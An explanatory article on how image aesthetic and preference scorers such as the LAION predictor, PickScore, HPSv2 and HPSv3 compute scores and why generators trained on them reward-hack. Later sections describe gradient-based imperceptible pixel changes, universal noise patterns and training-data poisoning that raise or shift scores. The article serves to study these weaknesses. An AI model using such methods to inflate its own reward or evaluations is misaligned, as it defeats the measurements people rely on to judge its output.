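# Why learned image aesthetic and preference scorers are easy to game

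## What image scorers do and what it means to game one

An image scorer is a machine-learning model that takes a picture and returns a single number for how good it looks or how strongly people would prefer it to others. Researchers build one by collecting human judgements of images and training a neural network to predict them. Human judges are slow and expensive, while a scorer can rate a billion images, so developers of image-generating systems use scorers to choose training pictures, to compare finished systems, and to train systems directly on the scores. These uses assume that a higher score means a better picture. The assumption holds reasonably well for ordinary pictures, but much less well for pictures chosen or made because they score high.

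### Generators, prompts and embeddings

A generator, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or FLUX, is a model that makes an image from a text description, called a prompt. Most current generators start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image that fits the prompt remains. Different starting noise gives a different image for the same prompt, and some of these images are better than others, so it helps to make several and choose.

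Scorers usually work on an embedding of the image rather than its raw pixels. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that represents what is in the image. An encoder, a large network trained earlier for a different purpose, produces the embedding, and it gives similar embeddings to images with similar content. Text encoders do the same for sentences.

Most scorers use CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two together on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. Each training step compared every image in a batch of 32,768 with every caption in the batch, roughly a billion pairings. It moved the embeddings of each true pair closer together and pushed those of mismatched pairs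 apart. After training, the embedding of a dog photograph is near that of "a photo of a dog" and far from that of "a bowl of soup". The closeness of the two embeddings therefore measures how well a text fits an image.

This procedure doesn't involve rating pictures for quality. Some web captions do judge the picture ("stunning", "award-winning"), which is probably part of why a scorer can predict people's ratings from CLIP's embeddings at all. But how well an image matches its caption is a weak guide to which images people prefer. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) tested a large version of CLIP on which of two images a user had preferred. The model reached 60.8% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for guessing (which is above 50% because the scoring gave credit for ties).

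### Two families of scorer

Aesthetic predictors take only an image and predict the average rating people would give it. The standard example is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes its target as people's answer to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" Training adjusts only the head, a small, simple formula that converts CLIP's embedding of the image into a rating, and leaves CLIP itself unchanged, or "frozen". Because the prompt isn't an input, an attractive picture of a cat gets the same score whether the user asked for a cat or a tractor.

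Preference scorers rate an image together with its prompt. They learn from people's choices between two or more images for the same prompt, and training adjusts the scorer until the preferred image tends to get the higher score. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presented the first general-purpose scorer of this kind, trained on comparisons by recruited annotators. PickScore (Kirstain and colleagues) was trained instead on choices by users of a web app, who judged images they had requested themselves. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPSv2, which was trained on images from a wider range of generators. For *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), annotators judged aesthetics, detail and fit to the prompt separately as well as overall, and the resulting scorer, MPS, can return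 a score for each. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaced CLIP with a much larger vision-language model, a language model that accepts images as well as text.

| Scorer | Year | Takes the prompt? | Encoder | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor (V2) | 2022 | No | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Ratings from 1 to 10 of photographs, generated images and logos |
| ImageReward | 2023 | Yes | BLIP, an image-and-text model comparable to CLIP | About 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators |
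| PickScore | 2023 | Yes | CLIP-H | About 584,000 choices by web-app users |
| HPSv2 | 2023 | Yes | CLIP ViT-H/14 | About 798,000 choices by contracted annotators, test set included |
| MPS | 2024 | Yes | CLIP-H | About 918,000 image pairs, each judged on four dimensions, test set included |
| HPSv3 | 2025 | Yes | Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model | About 1.17 million comparisons, some involving real photographs |

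All preference scorers are used differently from how they are trained. Training compares images that share a prompt, so it only teaches the scorer which image should score higher. In use, as *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) points out, the scorer gives each image-prompt pair a standalone number, which people then treat as an absolute measure of quality.

### Four uses

Developers use scores to filter training data, pick the best of several images for one prompt, and rank generators. They also use scores as a reward, training or steering a generator to produce images that score higher.

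LAION built its predictor to filter images. It sorted 2.37 billion images with English captions by predicted rating and published subsets above various thresholds. The team behind Stable Diffusion trained version 1 on the images that scored 5 or higher, some 600 million, or about a quarter of the total. Only 625,000 reached 6.5. Aesthetic predictors also help select training data for newer scorers. To choose real photographs as examples of high quality for HPSv3's training data, Ma and colleagues ran an aesthetic predictor over their collection and kept the top tenth of each category, 57,759 pictures. Images that the older model overrates are therefore likely to be over-represented among the newer model's high-quality examples.

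Best-of-n means generating n images for one prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Xu and colleagues demonstrated it with 64 images per prompt. It takes computing time but requires no access to the inside of the generator.

Generators are ranked by their average scores. Wu and colleagues run each generator on 3,200 fixed prompts and report its mean HPSv2 score, and the benchmark for HPSv3 uses 12,000 prompts. Scorer errors matter less here than in the other three uses, because errors on single images partly cancel in the average. In Ma and colleagues' tests, an aesthetic predictor picked the preferred image in only 59.9% of pairs from their own test set, yet its ranking of generators had a correlation of 0.76 with the human ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order. The averages are informative only if no generator has been tuned to the scorer that ranks it.

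The score has the most influence when it is used as a reward. Xu and colleagues' method calculates which way to adjust each of the generator's internal settings to raise the ImageReward score, then makes those small adjustments. Noise optimisation leaves the generator unchanged and uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the starting noise of a single image. A scorer can also be used indirectly, to label some candidate images as better and others as worse. The generator then trains on the labelled pairs. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) builds training data this way for filling in missing parts of pictures, using public scorers that include PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3.

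Researchers still use the older scorers. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, noted that as of January 2026 LAION had released no successor to its predictor, which researchers still used both to curate data and to evaluate generators. In November, *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026) evaluated its generators with PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and an aesthetic score. PickScore is also still used as a reward. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained FLUX.2-dev, a current open generator, on PickScore and a new preference scorer. They built the new scorer from about five million votes on the Arena website, where visitors compare images from competing generators. It is hard to know how much the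 big commercial generators depend on such scorers. Taylor and colleagues observe that developers have grown reluctant to say what their training data contain.

### What counts as gaming

Gaming a scorer, or reward hacking, means raising the score without raising the quality it is meant to measure. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training a generator towards higher scores reinforces any change that raises the score, whether or not it improves the pictures. *AutoRubric-T2I* lists brightness, contrast, saturation and a generally attractive style as features that a generator can exploit while ignoring what the prompt asked for. Ban and colleagues found that, with both PickScore and their own new scorer, the reward kept climbing while actual quality levelled off and then fell.

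By this definition, a rising score alone is never evidence for or against gaming. Someone has to measure quality another way, usually by asking people, and check whether the two measures diverge.

Three faults in a scorer are easy to confuse. The first is inaccuracy on average, meaning that the scorer often disagrees with people over some collection of images. How often it disagrees depends heavily on the collection. On the Pick-a-Pic test set, Kirstain and colleagues found that an aesthetic predictor scored 56.8%, no better than guessing. On the HPSv2 test set, Wu and colleagues measured 76.8% for an aesthetic predictor, close to the 78.1% rate at which one human annotator agreed with another. Inaccuracy does limited damage if the errors are random, because best-of-n will gain less than it should but the winning images won't be pushed towards one particular look.

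A scorer can also be biased in a consistent direction even when its accuracy looks respectable. Taylor and colleagues found that the LAION predictor rates realistic images above abstract ones. When the predictor is used to filter training data, this bias has an immediate effect, because abstract images fall below the threshold and are removed. In best-of-n selection, the bias may have no effect. If all 64 candidates are photographs, a general advantage for photographs cannot change which one wins.

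Whether a scorer can be gamed depends on whether some pictures score high but look bad, and whether a search can reach them. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this. Suppose a scorer has a blind spot that affects one generated image in a thousand and lifts its score above that of every normal picture. On a test set of ordinary pairs, the blind spot would lower accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points at most, too little for anyone to notice. Best-of-64 would run into it for about 6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 for about 63%. Noise optimisation and reward training do not rely on chance, because they compute which changes raise the score and can move directly towards the blind spot. They also move the images away from anything the human raters judged. *HPSv3++* (2026) describes this drift during training as a cause of both miscalibrated scores and reward hacking. A consistent bias is the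 easiest flaw to exploit, because every step in its direction raises the score.

A scorer can agree well with people's judgments and still be easy to game. Picking tomatoes by colour works well in a garden, where red fruit is mostly ripe and tastes good. But if a wholesaler starts paying growers by redness, they can pick the fruit green and turn it red with ethylene gas, which doesn't give it the flavour of vine-ripened fruit. Redness still predicts taste in the garden, but it is no longer a reliable guide to the wholesaler's fruit. This can also happen without cheating. A gardener who saves seed from the reddest fruit each year will eventually grow very red tomatoes, but has no reason to expect sweet ones. Similarly, HPSv3's published accuracy of 85.4% on the HPSv2 test set was measured on pictures from generators that nobody had tuned to HPSv3, so it doesn't show how accurate the scorer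 would be on pictures from a generator that had been.

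## How a scorer turns an image into a number

When a bad picture scores high, the cause is in how the scorer computes the number from the pixels. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is the easiest scorer to understand, because CLIP converts the image into an embedding and the part that LAION trained reduces to a short formula applied to that embedding. Preference scorers are more complicated, but PickScore and HPSv2 contain nearly the same formula.

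### From pixels to an embedding

The predictor first shrinks the picture, because the version of CLIP it uses, ViT-L/14, takes only squares of 224 by 224 pixels. The standard procedure scales a picture down until its shorter side measures 224 pixels, then discards everything outside the central square. Many generators produce pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so each pixel that reaches the encoder averages about 21 original ones, and a finger 20 pixels wide shrinks to just over 4.

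The encoder divides the square into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and passes them through a stack of layers that combine information from different patches. The result is the embedding, a list of 768 numbers. LAION did not train the encoder further, so it still reflects CLIP's original training on captions. That training did little to make the encoder distinguish a hand with five fingers from one with six, because a caption like "woman holding a cup" fits both pictures equally well.

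The predictor then scales the embedding to unit length by dividing all 768 numbers by the same amount, so that their squares add up to 1. Each embedding can be pictured as an arrow. Scaling makes all the arrows equally long, so only their direction can affect the score.

### Five layers, one formula

The head uses five linear layers to turn the 768 numbers into the rating. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, part of a public library of image scorers, shows that the layers output 1,024, 128, 64, 16 and finally one number. To produce each output, a linear layer multiplies every input by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. The first layer has 768 × 1,024 weights and 1,024 constants, and the five together have 927,969 trainable numbers. A copy of the released weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *sac-logos-ava1-l14-linearMSE* by ttj, shows the same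 total, rounded to 928,000.

Designers of neural networks normally put an activation function, a simple non-linear step, between linear layers. The most common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The lines that would insert ReLU in the predictor's code are commented out, so they don't run. The layers have only dropout between them, which sets a random 10% or 20% of the numbers to zero during training and does nothing when the finished predictor rates a picture.

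Without activation functions, the five layers do no more than one layer could. Write e for the embedding, A₁ for the first layer's table of weights and c₁ for its constants, and likewise for the second layer. Feeding the output of the first layer into the second gives

A₂(A₁e + c₁) + c₂ = (A₂A₁)e + (A₂c₁ + c₂)

The right-hand side is again a table of weights applied to e, plus some constants, so the two layers equal a single linear layer. Repeating the step for the other three layers leaves

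score = w·e + b

Here w is a list of 768 weights, b is a constant, and w·e means multiplying each number in the embedding by its weight and adding up the results. Anyone with the released file could calculate these 769 numbers once, use them in place of the 928,000 trained numbers in the five layers, and get the same scores, apart from rounding.

LAION's founder, Schuhmann, trained several heads and found that versions with ReLU predicted people's ratings with slightly smaller errors. He still chose the linear one because he preferred the pictures it ranked highest when he used it to sort LAION's images. In a video that Taylor and colleagues tracked down, he explained that it had worked best "just from visual inspection". The ReLU variant is still in circulation, and camenduru's copy of the project, *improved-aesthetic-predictor*, includes one next to the linear versions. A ReLU head applies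 different linear formulas to different ranges of embeddings, so its layers do not collapse into a single formula, and the change that raises the score most can differ from picture to picture. That change is just as easy to calculate as before, and the score still doesn't depend on the prompt.

The idea of a linear formula on top of CLIP came from Katherine Crowson, a developer of image-generation tools. In December 2021 Crowson, posting as RiversHaveWings (2021), computed embeddings for about 220,000 rated photographs with a smaller CLIP encoder and fitted a linear regression to their average ratings. The post presents the result as a direction that can increase the "aestheticness" of generated pictures, with a witch and some variants of *Starry Night* as examples. The earliest of these heads was therefore a target for generation from the start, not a tool for filtering or ranking images.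 LAION's project notes describe a related use in image search, where a tool adds the same "aesthetic embedding" to the embedding of every user's query and rescales the sum.

### What a single direction does to the score

Because e has length 1, the formula can be written with only one quantity that varies from picture to picture:

score = b + |w| cos θ

|w| is the length of w, and θ is the angle between w and the picture's embedding. The smaller the angle, the higher the score. Turning an embedding towards w therefore raises the score of any picture, whatever it shows, until the two point the same way. The best possible embedding is w itself, scaled to unit length. It is the same for every prompt. Possibly no picture has exactly this embedding, because images may fill only part of the sphere. But someone who wants a higher score needs only to get closer.

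Most changes to an embedding don't affect the score. An embedding with 768 coordinates and a fixed length can turn in 767 independent directions, and from any starting point, a small turn in 766 of them leaves the score unchanged. Those 766 directions must encode nearly everything that distinguishes one picture from another, including most of what can go wrong in a picture.

Suppose an embedding had three coordinates instead of 768. The first represents saturated light, the second landscape, and the third malformed hands, with negative values for well-formed ones. (In real embeddings, a property such as saturated light is spread over many coordinates.) If training produces w = (3, 2, 0) and b = 4, the score is three times the first coordinate plus twice the second, plus 4.

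| Picture | Saturated light | Landscape | Malformed hands | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.894 | 5.4 |
| Original with the hands repaired | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.894 | 5.4 |
| Original with more saturated light | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.693 | 6.6 |
| Best possible embedding | 0.832 | 0.555 | 0 | 7.6 |

Repairing the hands adds nothing to the score, because their weight is zero. Raising the first coordinate from 0.2 to 0.6 adds 1.2 points. The third coordinate must shrink to 0.693 to keep the arrow at unit length, but the hands are still malformed. The difference between 5.4 and 6.6 matters in practice because researchers commonly treat 6.5 as the threshold for a high-quality picture. Taylor and colleagues mention one study of attacks on generators that measured how good the output looked by the share of images scoring above 6.5. A filter set at 6.5 would keep the oversaturated picture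 with bad hands and remove the restrained one with good hands.

The best possible embedding has a zero in the third column because an embedding's length is fixed, so anything without weight leaves less room for saturated light and landscape. This doesn't penalize bad hands in particular, since well-formed hands would lower the score just as much. The effect of a small defect is also tiny. A defect that takes up 0.1 on its own axis shrinks the other two coordinates by half a percent, which lowers the maximum score of 7.6 by less than 0.02.

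A linear formula also can't represent a preference that peaks. Most people who like warm evening light in a photograph would stop liking it at some point if the photographer kept adding more, so their ratings would rise and then fall. The formula's score can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat along each direction, so training fits the steady slope that best matches the rated pictures. That slope may be a decent approximation until someone searches for high scores, which leads past the point where people's ratings would start to fall.

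A scorer can miss a defect because of its encoder or its head, and the two problems need different fixes. If five fingers and six produce the same embedding, no head can recover the difference, and collecting better ratings will not help as long as the encoder stays frozen. If the embedding does register the extra finger but w gives it no weight, a head trained on other ratings might do better. Either problem can occur even if the raters dislike the defect. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that generators trained on a variety of scorers all produced images with visible artefacts. This is consistent with the idea that some defects don't lower the score, but it doesn't show whether the encoders or the heads missed them.

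### How preference scorers differ

To build most preference scorers, developers train the encoder itself rather than only a small head on top of a frozen one. Most of these scorers also use the prompt, either by comparing it with the image or by combining the two inside the network.

| Scorer | What training changes | How the score arises |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | The head only | Weighted sum of the 768 numbers, plus a constant |
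| PickScore | CLIP's image and text encoders | Similarity of the image and text embeddings, times a constant |
| HPSv2 | The last 20 layers of the image encoder and the last 11 of the text encoder | Similarity of the image and text embeddings, times a constant |
| ImageReward | A new head and most likely the later part of BLIP, with some layers frozen | Head applied to features that combine image and text |
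| HPSv3 | All of Qwen2-VL-7B and a new head | Head gives a mean and a spread |

PickScore and HPSv2 have no head at all. Both multiply the text embedding by the image embedding, number by number, and add up the results:

s(p, x) = T × (E_text(p) · E_image(x))

In this formula, p is the prompt, x is the image, the two E's are the encoders, and T is a constant that sets the scale. CLIP uses this formula to measure how well a caption fits an image. Fine-tuning (training an existing network further on new data) moves the embeddings so that the image people preferred ends up closer to the prompt than the one they rejected.

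Fine-tuning changes CLIP relatively little. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore for 4,000 steps of 128 comparisons each, which took under an hour on eight processors. Wu and colleagues used the same number of steps and comparisons for HPSv2 and left the earlier layers of both encoders unchanged. Each model was therefore fine-tuned on about half a million comparisons, whereas the original CLIP training uses hundreds of millions of captioned images. The fine-tuned models probably still miss much of what the original encoder drops. Wu and colleagues also chose their training settings by accuracy on the HPSv2 test set, so their published accuracy on that set is probably a little too high.

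For any one prompt, the text embedding is fixed. T × E_text(p) then plays the part of w, with b equal to zero, and the score is once again a linear formula in the image embedding. Everything said about the LAION predictor's single direction and its weightless defects applies to PickScore and HPSv2 too, one prompt at a time. What the prompt adds is that the direction can now vary. How far it varies depends on how much the text embeddings have in common. Each of them can be split into an average over all prompts and a remainder specific to the prompt, and the score splits in the same way:

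s(p, x) = T × (average · E_image(x)) + T × (remainder(p) · E_image(x))

The first term does not depend on the prompt, so it is in effect an aesthetic predictor inside a preference scorer. A generator can raise it whether or not the image matches what the user asked for. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often gives the more attractive picture a higher score than the more faithful one, which is what a large first term would produce.

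PickScore and HPSv2 are also built on the same ViT-H/14 model, according to *ReNO* (2024), which describes a method for noise optimisation. MPS starts from a CLIP model of this type as well. Researchers who select images with PickScore often report HPSv2 as a second check, but both scorers are likely to miss details that the original encoder lost, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between scorers with unrelated encoders.

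ImageReward's encoder, BLIP, combines the picture and the text through cross-attention, whereas CLIP reduces each to a finished embedding before comparing them. In cross-attention, the representation of each word draws on particular patches of the image, and a head turns the combined result into the score. In principle, the scorer can therefore check whether the red object is the cube or the ball. Xu and colleagues found that the model soon began to memorise its training examples, and that freezing a suitable number of BLIP's layers improved the result. The choice of encoder had more effect than the quantity of data. The BLIP version predicted people's preferences in 63.1% of cases after training on comparisons for 1,000 prompts, while a CLIP version trained on 8,000 prompts reached 63.0%.

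HPSv3 departs furthest from the small-head design. Ma and colleagues added a head to Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with about seven billion parameters, and trained all of it on 48 processors. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the developers' own paper is the better source, and it gives Qwen2-VL-7B both where it describes the training and where it compares encoders. Ma and colleagues resized their training images to 448 by 448 pixels. This keeps four times as many pixels as the LAION predictor does, so small details such as fingers are more likely to survive.

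The larger model accounts for most of HPSv3's gain in accuracy. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP ViT-H/14 under the same conditions, it predicted 63.5% of the choices in their own test set, compared with 76.9% for the full HPSv3. The gap was much smaller on the older HPSv2 test set, 82.3% against 85.4%. A vision-language model doesn't always do better than CLIP. The two-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL beat CLIP by about three points on the newest test set but did worse on the other three, sometimes only slightly.

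### The pairwise loss

Training adjusts a model to reduce a quantity called the loss. For the LAION predictor, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. If people gave a picture 6 on average and the predictor returns 5, the loss is 1. A score of 6 is therefore an estimate that people would rate the picture 6 on average, at least for pictures like the rated ones.

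Preference scorers have no ratings to aim at, only choices. Their loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

s₁ is the score of the picture people preferred and s₂ the score of the other one, both for the same prompt. The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns the difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 points for the preferred picture gives 95%. The loss is small when the scorer assigned a high probability to the choice people actually made, and large when it was confident and wrong. A correct lead of 3 points costs 0.05, equal scores cost 0.69, and a lead of 3 points for the wrong picture costs 3.05. Training makes small adjustments that reduce this cost over hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

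ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 all use this loss, though their developers write it differently. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine pictures per prompt and split each ranking into pairs, so nine pictures could yield 36 comparisons. For PickScore, Kirstain and colleagues allowed ties, and the training target for a tie is 50% for each picture, which pulls their scores together. Ma and colleagues changed the loss more in HPSv3. Its head gives each picture a bell curve of possible scores, with a mean and a spread, and the loss averages the sigmoid over both pictures' curves. When the spreads are wide, the probability stays closer to 50% and a label that contradicts the scorer adds less to the loss, so careless or arbitrary choices have less effect. The change raised accuracy from 70.6% to 72.8% on the Pick-a-Pic test set and by 0.6 points on HPSv3's own test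 set.

The training loss depends only on the difference between two images' scores. Adding 5 points to the score of every image for one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so training provides no basis for using the same cut-off for all prompts. Scores from different scorers aren't comparable either. In benchmarks by the scorers' developers, image generators' average scores range from about 23 to 28 on HPSv2, from −1.2 to 0.3 on ImageReward, and from −0.2 to 10.6 on HPSv3.

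The loss also rewards any feature that helps to tell preferred pictures from rejected ones, whether or not it is the reason for the choice. Suppose better generators tend to produce glossier pictures, but users choose them because the anatomy is right. A scorer can lower its loss by rewarding gloss, which is easier to detect in a small picture than correct anatomy. On ordinary pictures from those generators, it would be right nearly as often as a scorer that checked the anatomy. But it would also favor a glossy picture with bad anatomy, which the other scorer would mark down. And unless raters saw overly glossy pictures and rejected them, the loss contains no information about how much gloss is too much.

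Another weakness of CLIP-based scorers is that they give very similar scores to pictures for the same prompt. If T is 100, similarities of 0.28 and 0.27 become scores of 28 and 27, and the loss treats that one-point lead as a 73% chance of being preferred. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) shows examples of tightly bunched scores within a group of pictures, both from CLIP and from HPSv2.1, an improved release of HPSv2. This is a problem in a common form of reward training, where the generator makes several pictures for one prompt and the training procedure subtracts the group's average score from each picture's score, then divides by the group's spread. Four pictures that score 27.0, 27.1, 27.2 and 27.3 then have almost exactly the same influence on the generator as four that score 20, 23, 26 and 29, so if differences of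 a tenth of a point are noise, the generator is learning from noise. The paper describes this as a direct route to reward hacking, because training keeps making small gains in score while the pictures get worse.

### Changes too small to see

Changes that people barely notice can raise a picture's score, as can changes to visible properties such as light or gloss. Every step from the pixels to the score is a calculation that a computer can trace backwards to find how slightly brightening or darkening each pixel would affect the score. The list of these effects is called the gradient.

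A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. If someone changed each value by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, always in the direction that raises the score, no viewer would see a difference. Each change has a tiny effect on the score, but the effects add up because they all raise it. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, since about half of them would lower the score. If all values had equal influence, the coordinated changes would move the score about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as far as typical random ones.

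An ordinary encoder has no protection against this. CLIP learned from pictures that people had put on the web, which would practically never contain a pattern of tiny changes calculated against CLIP itself, so its training did not correct the effect of such patterns on the embedding. Adversarial training tries to correct it by deliberately including them. In the LAION predictor, the encoder matters most because the head contributes only the direction w, while the encoder determines how small a change in the pixels is enough to turn the embedding that way. A new head would change the direction but leave the encoder as sensitive as before.

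Researchers knew about this weakness in aesthetic models before CLIP existed. In *A deep architecture for unified aesthetic prediction*, Murray and Gordo (2017) trained a network on about 250,000 photographs from an online competition site to predict the distribution of each photograph's ratings from 1 to 10. To find out what the network responded to, they set a slightly better or worse target for each test picture, then kept the network fixed and used the gradient to adjust the pixels until the prediction moved towards the target. Lowering a score was easier than raising it, but for most pictures they could raise the predicted average with changes that nobody could see. Some predictions rose by a point or more, while the network's typical error on normal photographs was about half a point. The largest changes were often in faces, foreground objects and areas in focus, although some were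 in the background.

Researchers later attacked quality scorers, a related group of models that judge technical faults such as blur and compression damage. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) describes a 2022 attack that computes a single noise pattern which raises a picture's score regardless of what the picture shows. This pattern plays the same role in pixels as the single direction in the LAION predictor's formula, and once computed, it can be applied to other pictures without further search. A 2023 version tailors the noise to each picture, so it works more often and is harder to see. Other researchers hide the changes in textured areas, where the eye is least likely to notice them.

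Direct tests of whether small pixel changes can raise a picture's score are hard to find for today's preference scorers. The nearest evidence is an attack on their training data. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) changed each value in a picture by at most 8 steps out of 255 and added the altered pictures to the training comparisons, which shifted the preferences of a CLIP-based scorer and of ImageReward. Although this attack did not target a finished scorer, it shows that small pixel changes can alter the representations these scorers depend on. For PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3, a computer can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the score, and their developers describe no training against such changes. All three are probably vulnerable, but how small a change would be enough for each is not known.

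Noise optimisation and reward training use the same gradient, but they apply it to the generator's starting noise or to the generator itself rather than directly to the pixels. *ReNO*, for example, backpropagates the gradients of HPSv2.1, PickScore, ImageReward and a plain CLIP score through the generator to its starting noise. The result is still limited to pictures the generator can make, and a generator trained to produce natural-looking pictures may be unable to produce the exact invisible pattern that would raise the score fastest. Noise optimisation keeps this restriction, while reward training loosens it because each adjustment to the generator also changes which pictures it can make.

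## Whose ratings the scorers learned from, and how noisy they are

The human ratings a scorer is trained on determine which changes to a picture raise its score. These ratings can be noisy, because people disagree with each other and are sometimes inconsistent themselves. They can also reflect the taste of a small or unusual group. Training on enough pictures removes most of the noise but not a taste that the raters share, because nothing in the data distinguishes that taste from quality.

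### The three datasets behind the LAION predictor

Taylor and colleagues traced the origin of the predictor's ratings using blog posts, code and data repositories, LAION's Discord server and an unlisted YouTube video by Schuhmann. They counted 428,632 training images from three collections.

| | AVA | SAC | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 photographs | 146,372 generated images | 26,730 images from the web |
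| Share of training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| Mean ratings per image | 210.1 | 1.2 | 1.48 |
| Raters | Users of a photography contest site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |
| What a rating measures | Quality as an entry on a set theme | Quality in general | Quality in general |

AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis) is ten years older than the other two. Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (2012) built it to help people organise and browse growing picture collections by aesthetic preference. They took its photographs and votes from DPChallenge, an English-language website where photographers enter themed contests and vote on the entries. Less than a third of the world's population was online in the decade the data cover, and most of those people lived in western countries. Taylor and colleagues infer that the votes mainly reflect the taste of western photographers.

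The SAC (Simulacra Aesthetic Captions) dataset dates from 2022. John David Pressman, then a researcher at Stability AI, ran a bot in online AI-art communities that let volunteers generate pictures and rate them from 1 to 10. Biderman's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* reports over 238,000 pictures and over 176,000 ratings. About 90,000 of the pictures never received a rating. The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings, or roughly 3,100 each on average. In the documentation, the dataset's makers described the volunteers as mostly open-source AI developers and enthusiasts, probably living in the United States and Europe, and warned that the ratings would lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric".

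LAION-Logos is the smallest of the three datasets and the hardest to find. LAION collected it to improve the predictor's scoring of pictures with text in them, and 18 volunteers supplied the ratings. Its documentation is one sentence long, and Taylor and colleagues found the dataset only through Schuhmann's video.

AVA contains about 53.7 million ratings, or 99.6% of the total, but its share of the influence is smaller because training targets each image's average rating and counts every image once, regardless of how many people rated it. A single volunteer's rating of a SAC picture therefore carries as much weight as about 210 votes on an AVA photograph. By this measure, the 50 most active SAC volunteers supplied roughly 30% of what the predictor learned from. Schuhmann explained in the video that he chose to include each dataset once because this worked best according to his "subjective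 taste", which he had also used to choose the linear head.

### Different questions on one scale

LAION describes the predictor's output as a measure of how much people like an image. The SAC and LAION-Logos volunteers rated something close to that, but DPChallenge voters judged how good a photograph was as an entry in a particular contest, such as one on skyscapes. Votes are comparable within a contest because they decide the ranking, but a 6 in one contest may not mean the same as a 6 in another.

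Murray and colleagues found that photographs in contests with negative themes, such as fear, tended to get lower scores. The predictor never receives the theme, so it can only learn to associate the lower scores with something visible in the photographs, such as darkness or distressed faces. Even a frightening photograph that won its contest could train the predictor to give frightening photographs low scores.

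Combining the datasets creates a similar problem. Suppose the AI enthusiasts rated pictures half a point higher than the photographers rated pictures of equal quality. The head could then reduce its loss by adding about half a point to the score of any picture that looked generated. Nobody appears to have checked whether the three groups used the scale in the same way, so the size and direction of this effect are unknown.

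Averaging also discards information that AVA was designed to keep, namely how many people gave each score from 1 to 10. If everyone gives one photograph a 5, and another gets a 2 from half the voters and an 8 from the rest, both average 5 and the predictor learns the same target for both. Murray and colleagues found that photographs that divided voters were often unconventional, for instance because they used a technique in a new way. They also criticised earlier datasets for detaching scores from their context, which made it hard to tell what models trained on those scores were measuring. Most pictures in SAC and LAION-Logos have a rating from only one person, so they have no disagreement to discard.

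### What averages out and what doesn't

Suppose that ratings of a picture typically scatter by 1.5 points around the average that a very large crowd would give it. The average of n independent ratings then has a typical error of

1.5 / √n

A single rating is off by about 1.5 points, and the average of 210 ratings by about 0.1. If two pictures have true averages of 6 and 5, the worse one comes out ahead about 32% of the time with one rating each, and almost never with 210 ratings each.

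The rating noise in AVA therefore explains little of a predictor's error. Murray and Gordo's network, trained on AVA, was typically off by about half a point on ordinary photographs. Noise in the averages contributes only about 0.1 of that, and the rest comes from what the network failed to learn.

SAC's ratings are about 15 times noisier per picture, yet this does less harm to the predictor than one might expect. A linear head has only 769 free numbers, so it can't memorise the whims behind 146,372 pictures. If someone fits such a formula to n single ratings by the standard method of least squares, noise in the ratings shifts its score for a typical training picture by about

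1.5 × √(769 / n)

For SAC alone, that comes to 0.11 points. So a head fitted to a hundred thousand unreliable ratings can be nearly as precise about a typical picture as an average of 200 votes on that picture. The error can be larger for unusual pictures, because few ratings constrain their scores. A search for high scores may well end up at such pictures.

Collecting more ratings doesn't remove a taste that the raters share. Suppose SAC's volunteers give fantasy scenes half a point more than the general public would, and they rate 10,000 fantasy scenes and 10,000 other pictures once each. The noise in the difference between the two group averages is only 1.5 × √(2/10,000), or about 0.02 points, but the difference still includes the full extra half point. If the same volunteers rated ten times as many pictures, the noise would fall below 0.01 and the half point would remain, so the predictor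 would only learn more precisely a preference that the public doesn't have.

Adding raters helps only if they differ from the existing ones. If liking for fantasy varies by about one point from person to person, the average taste of 50 people drawn at random from the public would differ from the public's average by about 0.14 points, and that of 18 people by about 0.24. SAC's volunteers had chosen to join AI-art communities, so another thousand members would probably have had similar tastes.

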